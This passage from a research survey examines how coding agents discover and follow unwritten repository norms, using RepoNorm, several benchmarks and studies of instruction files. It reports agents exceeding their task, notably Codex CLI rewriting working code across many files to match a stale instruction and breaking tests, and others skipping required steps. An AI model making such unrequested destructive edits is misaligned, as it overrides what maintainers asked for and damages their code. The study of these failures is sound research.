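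Other researchers avoid imitating human comments. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) tests several rewards, including one for comments that a second model can easily implement. *Sphinx* (2026), which is unrelated to the Python project, has a model write its own version of a change and derives comments from how that version differs from the merged code. This produces cleaner data but loses the record of refusals that makes review distinctive.

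### What reviewers miss, dispute and leave unsaid

Reviewers comment most on what the diff shows. It shows them a bad name, but they can spot a duplicated function only if they know the original exists elsewhere. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic check misses many references. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% of about 19,000 comments concerned correctness, logic or features, and 10.3% concerned style. Rules mined from such comments will cover individual lines much more than how a change fits the wider program.

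Reviewers also disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, though standards may have changed since then. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and any two of them agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. A rule drawn from one comment may only reflect one reviewer's taste. Support from a second reviewer would make it more credible. Comments from experienced reviewers may also deserve more weight, since *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that experienced reviewers tend to agree more.

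Reviewers' silence is the hardest evidence to interpret because its meaning depends on how often they object to breaches. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a team does or doesn't have a norm against some practice, and finds three changes using it that reviewers approved without objecting to the practice. If reviewers object to 90% of breaches, the probability that the norm exists falls to about 0.1%. If they object to only 10%, it falls to 42%. Vijayvergiya and colleagues give several reasons why the real objection rate may be low: a reviewer may mention a problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, may not know the norm, or may let a small breach pass.

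Many refusals also come without a reason. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 pull requests that projects had closed without merging, and 67.9% contained no explanation. The share was almost as high for the human pull requests, at 62.4%. Kleene collects threads only from merged pull requests, so it learns from objections that authors were able to resolve, but not from changes that a team rejected outright.

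The most basic norms may never come up in review because every colleague already follows them. Agents don't have that background, so reviews of their work should be a good place to find these norms written down, but *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests. Where reviews exist, other AI systems write much of the text, including 72% of the comments in the sample of *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). A team that mines review comments without checking who wrote them may be collecting another model's habits.

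People also correct agents without leaving a comment. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found 28 in which a reviewer had added commits before merging. When reviewers stepped in, with commits or comments, they were often addressing missing tests or the repository's own conventions. A later agent can find what a reviewer changed by comparing the reviewer's commit with the agent's, but the reason for the change may not be recorded anywhere.

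## Finding the norms that a task does not mention

A task description usually covers what the software should do after the change but omits most of what the project expects of any change. In two examples from He and colleagues, agents passed every functional check but still broke a project norm.

Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates, for instance to produce web pages. One task was to add an option that controls whether Jinja's "groupby" filter, which sorts items into groups, is case-sensitive. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote the option, added tests to two files and updated the function's documentation, and its patch passed all 171 checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires an entry in the changelog, the list of changes that users consult when they upgrade, and the agent didn't write one.

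Tiktoken splits text into tokens, the units that language models process. Its fast encoder rejects text that contains surrogates, which are half-characters that normally come in pairs. The existing code catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode text in overlapping chunks. It kept the repair when chunking was off, as the task required, but its new chunking code called the fast encoder without the repair. All 18 checks passed, even though malformed text that the old code handles would cause an error in the new code.

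### Unstated and unrecorded norms

Some norms are unstated, meaning that the task does not mention them but they are written somewhere the agent can look. Jinja's changelog rule, for example, was missing from the task but was in the contribution guide. An agent can find such norms by searching better. Other norms are unrecorded, meaning that they are not written anywhere the agent can look, so somebody has to supply them.

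The Tiktoken norm lies between the two. The comment explains the repair in one function, but no document says that new encoding functions need it too, so a reader has to infer the rule from evidence in the repository. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of omission in a case study of moving old business software to a new system. The agent carried over rules written as explicit validations but dropped rules that sat in optional query parameters or settings, including one that prevented users from deleting certain codes.

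He and colleagues built RepoNormBench, a benchmark that tests unstated norms and cases like Tiktoken's. They based every norm on a project's documentation, configuration, source code or tests, so the benchmark cannot include norms that leave no trace in any of these.

### How RepoNorm builds a norm

Their system, RepoNorm, reads a repository before anyone has set a task, and stores each norm in four parts:

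norm = (rule, scope, condition, exception)

From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", RepoNorm would take the rule "use pytest" (a testing tool), the scope "files in the tests folder" and the condition "when adding new tests", with no exception. Without the condition, an agent following the norm would convert every old test too, which is over-editing. RepoNorm stores the evidence separately from the scope, since a test file can show how a public function should behave without limiting the norm to test files.

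A fixed scan for stated rules collects instructions, documentation, configuration and automated workflows, and a language model suggests further files. The model drafts candidate norms from these texts with supporting quotations, and the program checks that every quotation appears in its source. A separate model call checks whether the quotation supports the rule, its scope and its condition. It also distinguishes requirements from recommendations and plain descriptions. For instance, a single command in an automated workflow doesn't establish a requirement for the whole repository.

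Practices that appear only in code take more work to find. Jinja's filters "first" and "random" each pick one item from a list. If the list is empty, both return Jinja's "undefined" value, which users can configure and which stands for a missing result. A model might propose from these two examples that every filter that reduces a list to one value returns the undefined value when the list is empty.

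RepoNorm then tests the proposal on code beyond the two filters it came from. A query lists every function in Jinja's filter file, and a model reads them all, or a sample if there are too many. The model labels each one it reads as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear.

| Filter | Result for an empty list | Label |
|---|---|---|
| first, last, random, min, max | The configured undefined value | Support |
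| sum | The starting value, normally zero | Counterexample |
| join | Empty text | Counterexample |

Five of the seven relevant filters agree. A tool that looks for rare exceptions to a common pattern, as Engler's did, might flag "sum" and "join" as possible bugs, and an agent that copied the majority might change them to match, even though zero is the right sum of no numbers. RepoNorm instead narrows the norm to filters that select an item from their input, then checks again. This excludes "sum" and "join", and the other five filters support the narrower norm. "Min" and "max" don't count as independent cases, because they share a helper function.

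RepoNorm allows one such narrowing at this stage. Without that limit, it could keep any hypothesis by excluding every counterexample. Even one narrowing could be tailored to fit five examples, but this one describes what the filters do, so it also gives a prediction for any filter added later.

### Git history and the final decision

RepoNorm uses Git history only to answer a specific question about a norm already under consideration. For the empty-list norm, it can check whether developers kept the behaviour when they moved Jinja's asynchronous filters, which can wait for data to arrive, next to the ordinary ones. They did, which adds a little support for the norm, but RepoNorm doesn't count the moved code as a second, independent example.

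History can't settle a decision by itself, and a search that finds nothing doesn't necessarily prevent acceptance. RepoNorm therefore uses history much more narrowly than CommitAtlas or Chronos. This keeps outdated practices from becoming norms, but it also prevents RepoNorm from discovering a norm whose only trace is an old commit message or a review comment.

Candidates from both sources then go through the same check. If the evidence needs interpretation, a model weighs it without seeing the overall verdict from the earlier stage, and fixed rules turn the model's findings into a decision. RepoNorm accepts a norm if current evidence supports it, the required checks are complete and no important conflict remains. It rejects a norm if current code contradicts the core of the rule. For example, the current code for "sum" would contradict a rule that "sum" must return the undefined value. All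 other candidates wait for review.

The check can also correct a norm once. For example, Jinja's "last" filter needs a list that it can read backwards, so a norm covering every input would get an extra condition and be checked again.

Coding agents receive the accepted norms as text files, arranged by the part of the repository they govern. Each norm is listed with its evidence and labeled as required, recommended, or observed in the code. An agent about to edit Jinja's filters can find the empty-list norm only if it chooses to open the page for that file.

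### Results with and without the norms

RepoNormBench contains 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, each asking for one new feature, and 160 norms. On average, eight or nine norms apply to a task. The agents ran on three small models in the same harness. For each task,

compliance = norms met / (norms met + norms broken)

and the reported figure is the average over tasks. Contribution norms concern what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation, a changelog entry and correct formatting. Behavioural norms concern what the program does and what other code relies on. Each cell below gives the result without RepoNorm, then with it.

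| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms met | 34% → 49% | 32% → 43% | 25% → 33% |
| Behavioural norms met | 96% → 96% | 95% → 94% | 88% → 90% |
| Norms absent from the task text met | 52% → 61% | 50% → 56% | 43% → 50% |
| Tasks passing all functional tests | 60% → 69% | 45% → 52% | 31% → 36% |
| Tasks passing all tests and norm checks | 3% → 8% | 2% → 5% | 1% → 2% |

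Agents met most behavioural norms without help, probably because a working feature satisfies many of them. Since agents can comply with a norm they have never read, the 43% to 52% in the third row doesn't mean that they discovered half of the unstated norms.

The clearest gains are in following contribution norms, though agents using RepoNorm still broke more than half of them. The gains in the first and third rows are larger than chance differences between tasks would explain, but the gains in functional tests may be due to chance.

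The results in the last row look poor partly because the row counts only patches that meet every norm. With RepoNorm, DeepSeek met 73% of all norms on average. If it met each norm independently with that probability, it would meet all eight or nine about 7% of the time, close to the actual 8% (10 of 121 tasks). Maintainers would not necessarily reject the other patches, since many maintainers would just ask for the missing changelog entry.

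He and colleagues also gave the agents general documentation of each repository, generated by a tool called CodeWiki. DeepSeek and Gemini passed about as many functional tests with it as with RepoNorm. But for all three models, compliance with norms that the task didn't mention stayed within two percentage points of the rate without help. An agent evidently doesn't learn what maintainers expect from contributors by reading how a program works.

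RepoNorm takes about nine minutes to prepare the norms for one version of a project, and every later task can reuse them. Most of the overhead comes from reading and applying the norms, with agents using 34% more tokens than they did without help.

### How accurate and complete the norms are

In a sample of 300 accepted norms, 86% were correct in every part. The average package holds about 142 norms, so about 20 of them probably contain an error. Some of these errors are minor, such as a slightly wrong scope, but an agent can't easily tell which norms to distrust.

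Coverage was much lower. RepoNorm's accepted norms fully covered 35 of the 160 norms in the benchmark and partly covered another 28, for a total of 39%. When a stronger model reviewed the undecided candidates and admitted more of them, full or partial coverage doubled to 78%, while precision fell to 75%. He and colleagues didn't give this larger collection to the coding agents, so it is unknown whether the extra norms would outweigh the extra errors.

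The benchmark's list of norms has weaknesses too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped to compile it, and GPT-6 Astra also judged RepoNorm's precision. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 126 of 140 norms, and with GPT-6 Astra on 114 of those 126, so the precision figure is reasonably sound. A separate review found all 42 sampled norms from the benchmark valid, but it can't show whether the list is complete. If language models tend to overlook a certain kind of norm, it may be missing from both RepoNorm's output and the list used to grade it.

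For documentation norms, the checks test whether the right document was changed, not whether the new text is true. He and colleagues wrote 341 patches that deliberately broke a norm, and the checks missed 39, all with misleading documentation. The gains in overall and contribution compliance remained when they left out the documentation checks. Agents also change documentation quite often. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found documentation changes in 37% of 28,574 agent pull requests that touched code.

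More seriously, nobody tested RepoNorm with only one of its two sources. Contribution norms usually come from guides and configuration files, while practices like the empty-list norm mostly concern behaviour, and compliance with behavioural norms barely changed. The measured benefit therefore probably comes mainly from stated rules. The search for counterexamples may still prevent bad advice, but these results don't show that it helps agents write better patches.

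### Do stronger models look for the rules?

The three coding models were small, and He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra only to help build the benchmark and judge norms. Two other benchmarks give some idea of how more capable models behave.

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied rules that open-source projects have written for AI contributors. They gave 106 issues from 49 repositories to agents running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the harness didn't load the relevant file automatically and nobody mentioned the rules, the agents opened it in 12 of 347 runs. Of 248 violations, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened the file.

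GPT-5.5 followed rules about disclosing AI assistance in 40% of unaided runs. This rose to 60% when an instruction file mentioned that the project had an AI policy, and to 76% when the file quoted the rule. Quoting the rule made almost no difference for rules about running certain checks before submitting. GPT-5.3-Codex followed these in 4% of unaided runs and in 8% with the rule quoted. But the model ran the checks in all 27 cases where a message after the work named the rule it had broken. A team may do better to test for compliance after the agent finishes than to rely on it having read the rule.

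*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of rules. The researchers turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave agents the documentation's address and told them to read it first. The agents tried to fetch it in only 29% of runs and obtained any of its rules in 13%, partly because the harness cut off long pages. On average, they followed 57% of the rules that applied. When all the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 92% of runs, and their average rose to about 66%.

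In one of the two harnesses, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the documentation in 76% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 3%, yet they followed almost the same share of the rules, 55% and 56%. One reason may be that many rules match what agents do anyway. Without the local file, agents followed 84% of the rules on language style, and having it raised that by less than two points. The file helped more with commit conventions, which are often peculiar to one project, raising compliance from about 62% to 89%. For example, Django's convention is to write the subject line of a commit in the past tense and end it with a full stop, while most projects do the opposite. Django also requires an issue number in the message, which Flask forbids.

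A reviewer who saw only the diff would have missed about half the violations among working solutions, because they occurred while the agent was working, for example when it skipped a required test run. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because 529 of the 823 checks use an approximation, such as treating words ending in "-ed" as past tense. However, using only the exact checks changed no model's compliance by more than five points.

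Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, found a similar weakness outside programming. Their simulated phone tasks had limits that the user didn't mention but an agent could discover. For example, when a user asked to free up space, the agent could find that some files had no backup. The best of 16 models satisfied every requirement in 48% of 205 scenarios. This score is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

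### Constraints from review discussions

Some norms appear only in what reviewers have said. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,787 such constraints for 495 issues. One Django issue concerned duplicate results from a database. Developers accepted a simple fix, then withdrew it because it failed with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro proposed the withdrawn fix, which passed all the benchmark's tests.

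Even the best agent satisfied all applicable constraints in only about half of its patches. This figure partly reflects constraints that the agents could not have known, because Yu and colleagues took some of them from the review of the same change the agent had to write. That review took place after the version of the repository the agent received, so the agent could find those constraints only if they were also recorded elsewhere. In the Django case, the first fix had been withdrawn earlier, which might have warned an agent that searched for it.

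*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026), whose team shares one member with RepoNorm's, offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers took constraints from review comments, built 303 repair tasks around them in other, compatible projects, and gave agents the same tasks with and without the constraint. One constraint, for example, says that an error about an unsupported data type must name the type. Among GPT-5.5's working repairs, 55% satisfied the constraint when the task did not mention it, and 71% did when the task included it. The 55% is hard to interpret because the new project may contain no sign that anyone there wants the constraint. But even when the task stated the constraint plainly, 29% of the working repairs broke it, so missing information is only part of the problem.

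| Study | Where the norm comes from | What the figures count | Norm not supplied | Norm supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The project's documents, code and tests | Norms met that the task omits, three small models | 43–52% | 50–61%, with RepoNorm |
| Truong and colleagues | Contributor documentation | Applicable rules followed, average of four models | 57% | 66% |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Reviews in another project | Working repairs that meet the constraint, GPT-5.5 | 55% | 71% |
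| Yu and colleagues | Reviews in the same project | Patches that break a constraint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 31% |

The rows measure different things, so their levels aren't comparable, but in each one the agents did better with the norms and still broke many of them. RepoNorm would therefore probably also help models stronger than the three it was tested with, though how much is unknown. A stronger model may apply a norm more reliably after reading it, as GPT-5.5's large gain suggests, but it may also need less help finding the contribution guide.

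*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, suggests two reasons why agents might skip a requirement they have recognised. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers, and many harnesses include an instruction to make minimal changes. An agent could take that instruction as a reason to leave out a changelog entry, although the minimal-diff norm was never meant to exclude work that the project requires.

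### When a norm is written nowhere

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies knowledge that developers have but never document. One of its tasks involved a program that finds passages relevant to a question. The program wraps each question in a fixed template before converting it to numbers, and the stored passages need the same template, or the two won't match properly. No document or comment states this. The agent's code ran without an error but failed every test, partly because it left out the template. The agent's reasoning gave no sign that it suspected anything was missing, so it had no reason to search or ask.

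Giving agents all the existing code that a solution needed raised the share of tasks they solved only from 19% to about 23%. Jiang and colleagues therefore had agents practise, much as Li had them practise on past commits. Their method, PRAXIS, removes the body of an existing function, has the agent rewrite it, then runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. It draws lessons from the differences, attaches them to the relevant functions, and shows them automatically when an agent later opens those functions.

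With these lessons, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 32% of the tasks instead of 19%, and GPT-5.5 solved 43% instead of 16%. GPT-5.5's starting score was oddly low for a newer model, and something in the set-up may have held it back. Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two percentage points. Displaying the lessons automatically also mattered, as DeepSeek solved 28% when they had to be retrieved by a search instead.

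The results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that at least some of this knowledge is in the code, although they describe it as existing "only in developers' minds". When a model drew the lessons directly from the source code, without any practice, DeepSeek solved 27% of the tasks, which achieved about two thirds of the full gain. Practice also relies on existing code, because it compares the agent's work with functions already in the repository. The method recovers unwritten norms that are reflected in the code, like Tiktoken's repair, but can't recover those that have left no trace there.

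Suppose the online shop's support staff write by hand to any customer who is in a legal dispute with the shop. Nobody has recorded this, because the refund program has never sent emails. An agent that has to add automatic refund emails could read every file and commit, practise on every function, and still send one to such a customer. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) reports that such errors usually come to light when somebody who knows the business recognises the violation in a clean patch that passes the tests. If the correction stays in a conversation, the next agent can make the same mistake. The paper proposes storing the failing case as a test together with the rule it broke, since a test alone would show what the program must do but not why.

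## Writing norms down in style guides and instruction files

Once somebody has put a norm into words, the team has to decide where to put it. Suppose the online shop has learned from its support staff that customers in a legal dispute must not receive automatic emails. A developer could change the email function so that it blocks these emails. The team could also add a line to the instruction file, or point agents to code that already handles the case correctly.

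Changing the email function is the safest option, because it works even if the agent hasn't read any instructions. But no program can recognise every breach of a norm such as "leave unrelated code alone", so that norm has to go into a style guide or an instruction file.

### An automatic check, a written line or an example

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) sorts the rules in instruction files by how a program could enforce them. Its examples come from the instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. One rule forbids the command "npm run compile", which a program can block before it runs. Another bans needless brackets around a single parameter, which a program can find in the source text. A third restricts new files to certain folders, which a program can check from the file's path alone. The last forbids one component from changing another through the other's stored settings. Detecting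 a violation of this rule requires understanding what the code is for, so Sharma has a language model judge it and only issue a warning.

Applied to the shop, the same reasoning gives different homes to different norms.

| Norm | Where to put it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation and import order | A formatter or linter (a program that flags style errors) | The program gets it right every time |
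| Install packages only with pnpm | A block on the other commands | The breach is a single, recognisable action |
| Payment code never imports from the web pages | A check on import lines | The breach is visible in the files |
| A bug fix leaves unrelated code alone | A line in the instruction file, and review | What counts as unrelated depends on the task |
| Customer numbers are text because browsers alter very long numbers | A line that includes the reason, and a test | Somebody may later ask for numbers, and the agent should object |
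| The layout of a new endpoint | A pointer to one good endpoint | One file shows many small choices that would take a page to describe |

Zhu and colleagues found that when the surrounding code contradicts an example, a written rule with a stated priority works much better than the example.

Many teams write down rules that a program already checks. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, found such rules in 62 of 100 instruction files from popular projects. They took their list of common mistakes from 14 web articles, so it reflects practitioners' advice rather than measured harm. Still, a duplicated rule adds to the agent's input on every run and helps the team very little.

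Automatic checks can also give the agent feedback while it works. Sharma's system, ContextCov, turned the instruction files of 12 projects into 788 checks and then gave an agent 300 bug-fixing tasks. When the agent had only the file, 67.0% of its final patches passed every check that applied. When the checks reported violations and the agent had up to five rounds to correct them, 88.3% did. When a second language model reviewed the patches against the file instead, 50.3% passed, fewer than with no reviewer. The agent with the checks also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3% against 53.0%.

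Some of the gain in compliance was to be expected, because the agent could correct its work against the same checks that were later used to grade it. The checks also raised false alarms. When people reviewed a sample of the violations reported in existing code, they judged 83% to be real. With about one in six reports wrong, the checks would annoy a human team, and an agent may contort its code to satisfy them.

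### Making a vague rule checkable

*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, uses a helpful standard for rules. Each rule should be narrow enough that the evidence from a run shows whether the agent followed it, broke it, or faced a case where it didn't apply. Many real instructions don't meet this standard. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 instructions from real instruction files. About 59% stated a concrete action directly, and at most 44% also described something that would leave a trace in the changed files. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

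Suppose the shop's instruction file contains the rule "Avoid unnecessary changes when fixing bugs, where possible." Nobody can check whether an agent has followed it, because "unnecessary" could refer to renaming, reformatting or restructuring, and "where possible" lets the agent excuse any of them. Voria and colleagues advise limiting each rule to one concrete behaviour and leaving out qualifiers like "when appropriate".

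The team therefore asks which unnecessary change has actually hurt it. In March, an agent fixing a rounding bug also renamed a function in the orders module. The tests passed, but the finance team's scripts, which live in another repository, called the function by its old name, and the monthly report failed. The rewritten rule is:

```
In a pull request labelled "bug", keep the names of all public
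functions in the orders module.
Exception: the issue itself asks for the new name.
Instead: suggest renames in the pull request description.
Reason: finance scripts outside this repository call these functions
by name. A rename broke the March report.
```

A short program can now list the module's public functions before and after the change and fail the pull request if a name has disappeared. The rule applies only to pull requests labeled "bug", and a person can allow the exception by adding a second label that switches the check off.

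The new rule is much narrower than the old sentence, so an agent could obey it and still rewrite the body of every function in the module. The team may want to also keep a general instruction to make small changes, though only a reviewer can judge whether a change follows it.

A check can also be stricter than the rule's author intended. Sharma's system treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma defends this by arguing that developers can override a false alarm, while nobody notices a missed violation. That argument is reasonable for a banned command, but less so for a rule with many legitimate exceptions.

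A person should read any check that a model writes. Voria and colleagues had a model write thousands of checks, and a person who inspected 94 of the accepted ones found that only 67 matched the instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction as the rule, for instance by requiring the exact filename it mentioned.

### Do agents obey the file?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of instruction files. It used 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already added an instruction file, and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without one. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task both without an instruction file and with one that a coding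 agent had generated by the method its maker recommends. The agents also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files.

The agents generally followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap is probably because projects whose files mention uv are more likely to use it. But on the same tasks, agents with a file also ran more tests, read more files and used project-specific tools more than agents without one.

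Voria and colleagues looked at real projects instead, and their results are less encouraging. They could check 2,053 instructions against commits that agents made while each instruction was in force. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the rest in some. Many instructions had only one or two relevant commits, which makes an all-or-nothing result more likely, but 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still followed either always or never.

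Some of the "never" cases may come from faulty checks. Nobody ran the same work without the instructions, so some of the "always" cases may be things agents do anyway. The two studies also measure different things, and an instruction that names a tool is about the easiest kind to obey. In the real commits, agents followed instructions about testing less often than those about how to write the code (49% against 64% on average). Instructions about the development process, such as commit formats and branches, had the lowest average of any large group at 34%, though that figure is based on only 50 instructions. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest enforcing such conventions with automatic checks at commit time.

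When agents ignore an instruction file, a common explanation is that the file is too long. Anthropic advises keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, and dos Santos and colleagues found that 42 of their 100 files were too large by that standard. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this explanation in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agent had to begin every function with a certain comment, which it never did unprompted. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around within the file, and in some sessions added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance.

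This is good evidence that an agent doesn't overlook a simple rule just because it is in a long file. It is weaker evidence about rules that need judgement, or about a file with a hundred rules that all apply at once. The task mattered more than the file, with compliance differing by 26 points between two of the five tasks. Within a session, the odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and McMillan noticed it only when analysing the data. If a rule has to hold in every function, a check at the end of the run would catch the functions where the agent forgot it.

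### Does obedience help agents finish tasks?

In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, it mostly didn't.

| Tasks | Instruction file | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by an agent | −0.5% | +20% |
| 138 new tasks | Generated by an agent | −2% | +23% |
| 138 new tasks | Written by the developers | +2.4% | up to +19% |

All three changes in success could be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, and using a stronger model to generate the file didn't consistently help.

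The agents cost more to run because they followed the instructions in the files, and the additional tests and searches took time and money. The project overviews in the files didn't offset this by saving work. Agents with an overview took just as many steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already supplied it.

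These results are weaker evidence against writing norms down than they may seem. Success here means passing tests of behaviour, which don't measure whether the agent added a changelog entry or kept the diff small. Instructions to do such things can raise the cost but not the score. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the descriptions of the 138 tasks to make them precise, which may have left less for the file to add. All the tasks were in Python, which models know well. They conclude that a file should contain only what the agent can't learn elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. For a team that wants cautious changes, this is an argument for leaving out the description of the folders and keeping the rule about the orders module.

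### When the file is out of date

A team may write "Use print() for progress messages" in its instruction file and later move all its code to a logging library without updating the file. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues showed that agents with no instruction on a point nearly always follow the existing code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that when a file contradicts the code, agents follow the written standard even where it is the worse guide, and that a stale file of conventions is worse than having no file.

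Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. They wrote 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. Each convention was used by the code in some projects and prescribed by the file in others, so an agent's general preference for a convention could not decide the result. In each project, the agent had to add a feature that involved four or five choices between the conflicting conventions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in all.

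With the stale file alone, 90.1% of Claude Code's choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code, even though its final reply pointed out that the two disagreed in 79 of 80 runs. It followed the file less than half the time only on how to store money and how to handle configuration.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in just two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it over-edited, rewriting existing code to match an outdated sentence left in the file and removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one case, the agent had replaced a named type with plain text constants, as the file prescribed, and the tests could no longer find the type.

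Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The harness puts the instruction file in the user's message, while code arrives only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. That would have required delivering the same stale sentence through both routes.

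The remedy is one sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. When documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, neither agent rewrote working code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run, which gave the team a list of lines to correct.

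The added sentence would mislead an agent whenever the file is right and the code is out of date. In the shop, 40 database calls use the old helper and six use the new one. If the instruction file says to use the new helper, the added sentence would give an agent reason to go back to the old one, the mistake JetBrains' reviewers had to correct. The same applies to a new security rule that most of the code still breaks.

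In the experiment, every disagreement came from a stale line. The following rough estimates for other projects assume that agents would treat a correct file exactly as they treated the stale ones. Without the sentence, agents would choose correctly in about 90% of the disagreements where the file is right and 4% of those where it is stale. With it, they would choose correctly in at most 9% and about 91%, respectively. The sentence would therefore improve the average only if more than about half of a project's disagreements came from stale lines.

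Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and no state of the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it against the code. A team can make the difference explicit: "New code uses the new helper. The older calls are waiting for migration, so don't copy them." Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and Wu tested what agents do when a project's file gives priority to the rule and the user's file gives priority to the code, so the result is unclear.

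A team can instead audit the file for stale lines. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied a personal repository of notes and scripts that agents edited daily for six weeks. A monthly audit by a language model found about half of the known stale statements, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. Such an audit is worth running, but a team can't assume that it will find every stale line.

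### Why instruction files keep growing

Some instruction files go stale because nobody updates them. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files never changed after the first commit. Files that people do maintain tend to keep growing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public projects and found that the number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's life. Two thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of the file, and then the file usually started growing again.

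Chakrabarti begins by explaining that a line is easier to add than to delete. A maintainer adds a line to address a mistake an agent has just made, but to delete one safely, the maintainer has to know that nothing will go wrong without it.

Testing what happens when an instruction is removed is a poor substitute for knowing why it is there. Suppose two instructions prevent the same mistake. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both brings the mistake back. A thorough test would have to try every combination of instructions, and a file with 39 instructions, the median in the study, has about 550 billion combinations. A maintainer who remembers why an instruction is there needs to consider only that instruction.

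A careful maintainer therefore deletes an instruction only if two things are true: somebody still knows the reason for it, and the instruction has become superfluous. For an instruction that is a commits old,

chance of deletion at age a = chance that the reason is still known at age a × chance that the instruction is superfluous

Suppose the chance of knowing the reason halves with every commit to the file, while the chance of being superfluous stays at 20%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

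| Age in commits | Reason still known | Chance of deletion | Share of instructions left | Share left if nobody ever forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 85.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 83.4% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.25% | 82.3% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 81.3% | 10.7% |

The chances of deletion shrink so quickly that they add up to only 20% even over unlimited time. About 81% of instructions are therefore never deleted, however many are superfluous.

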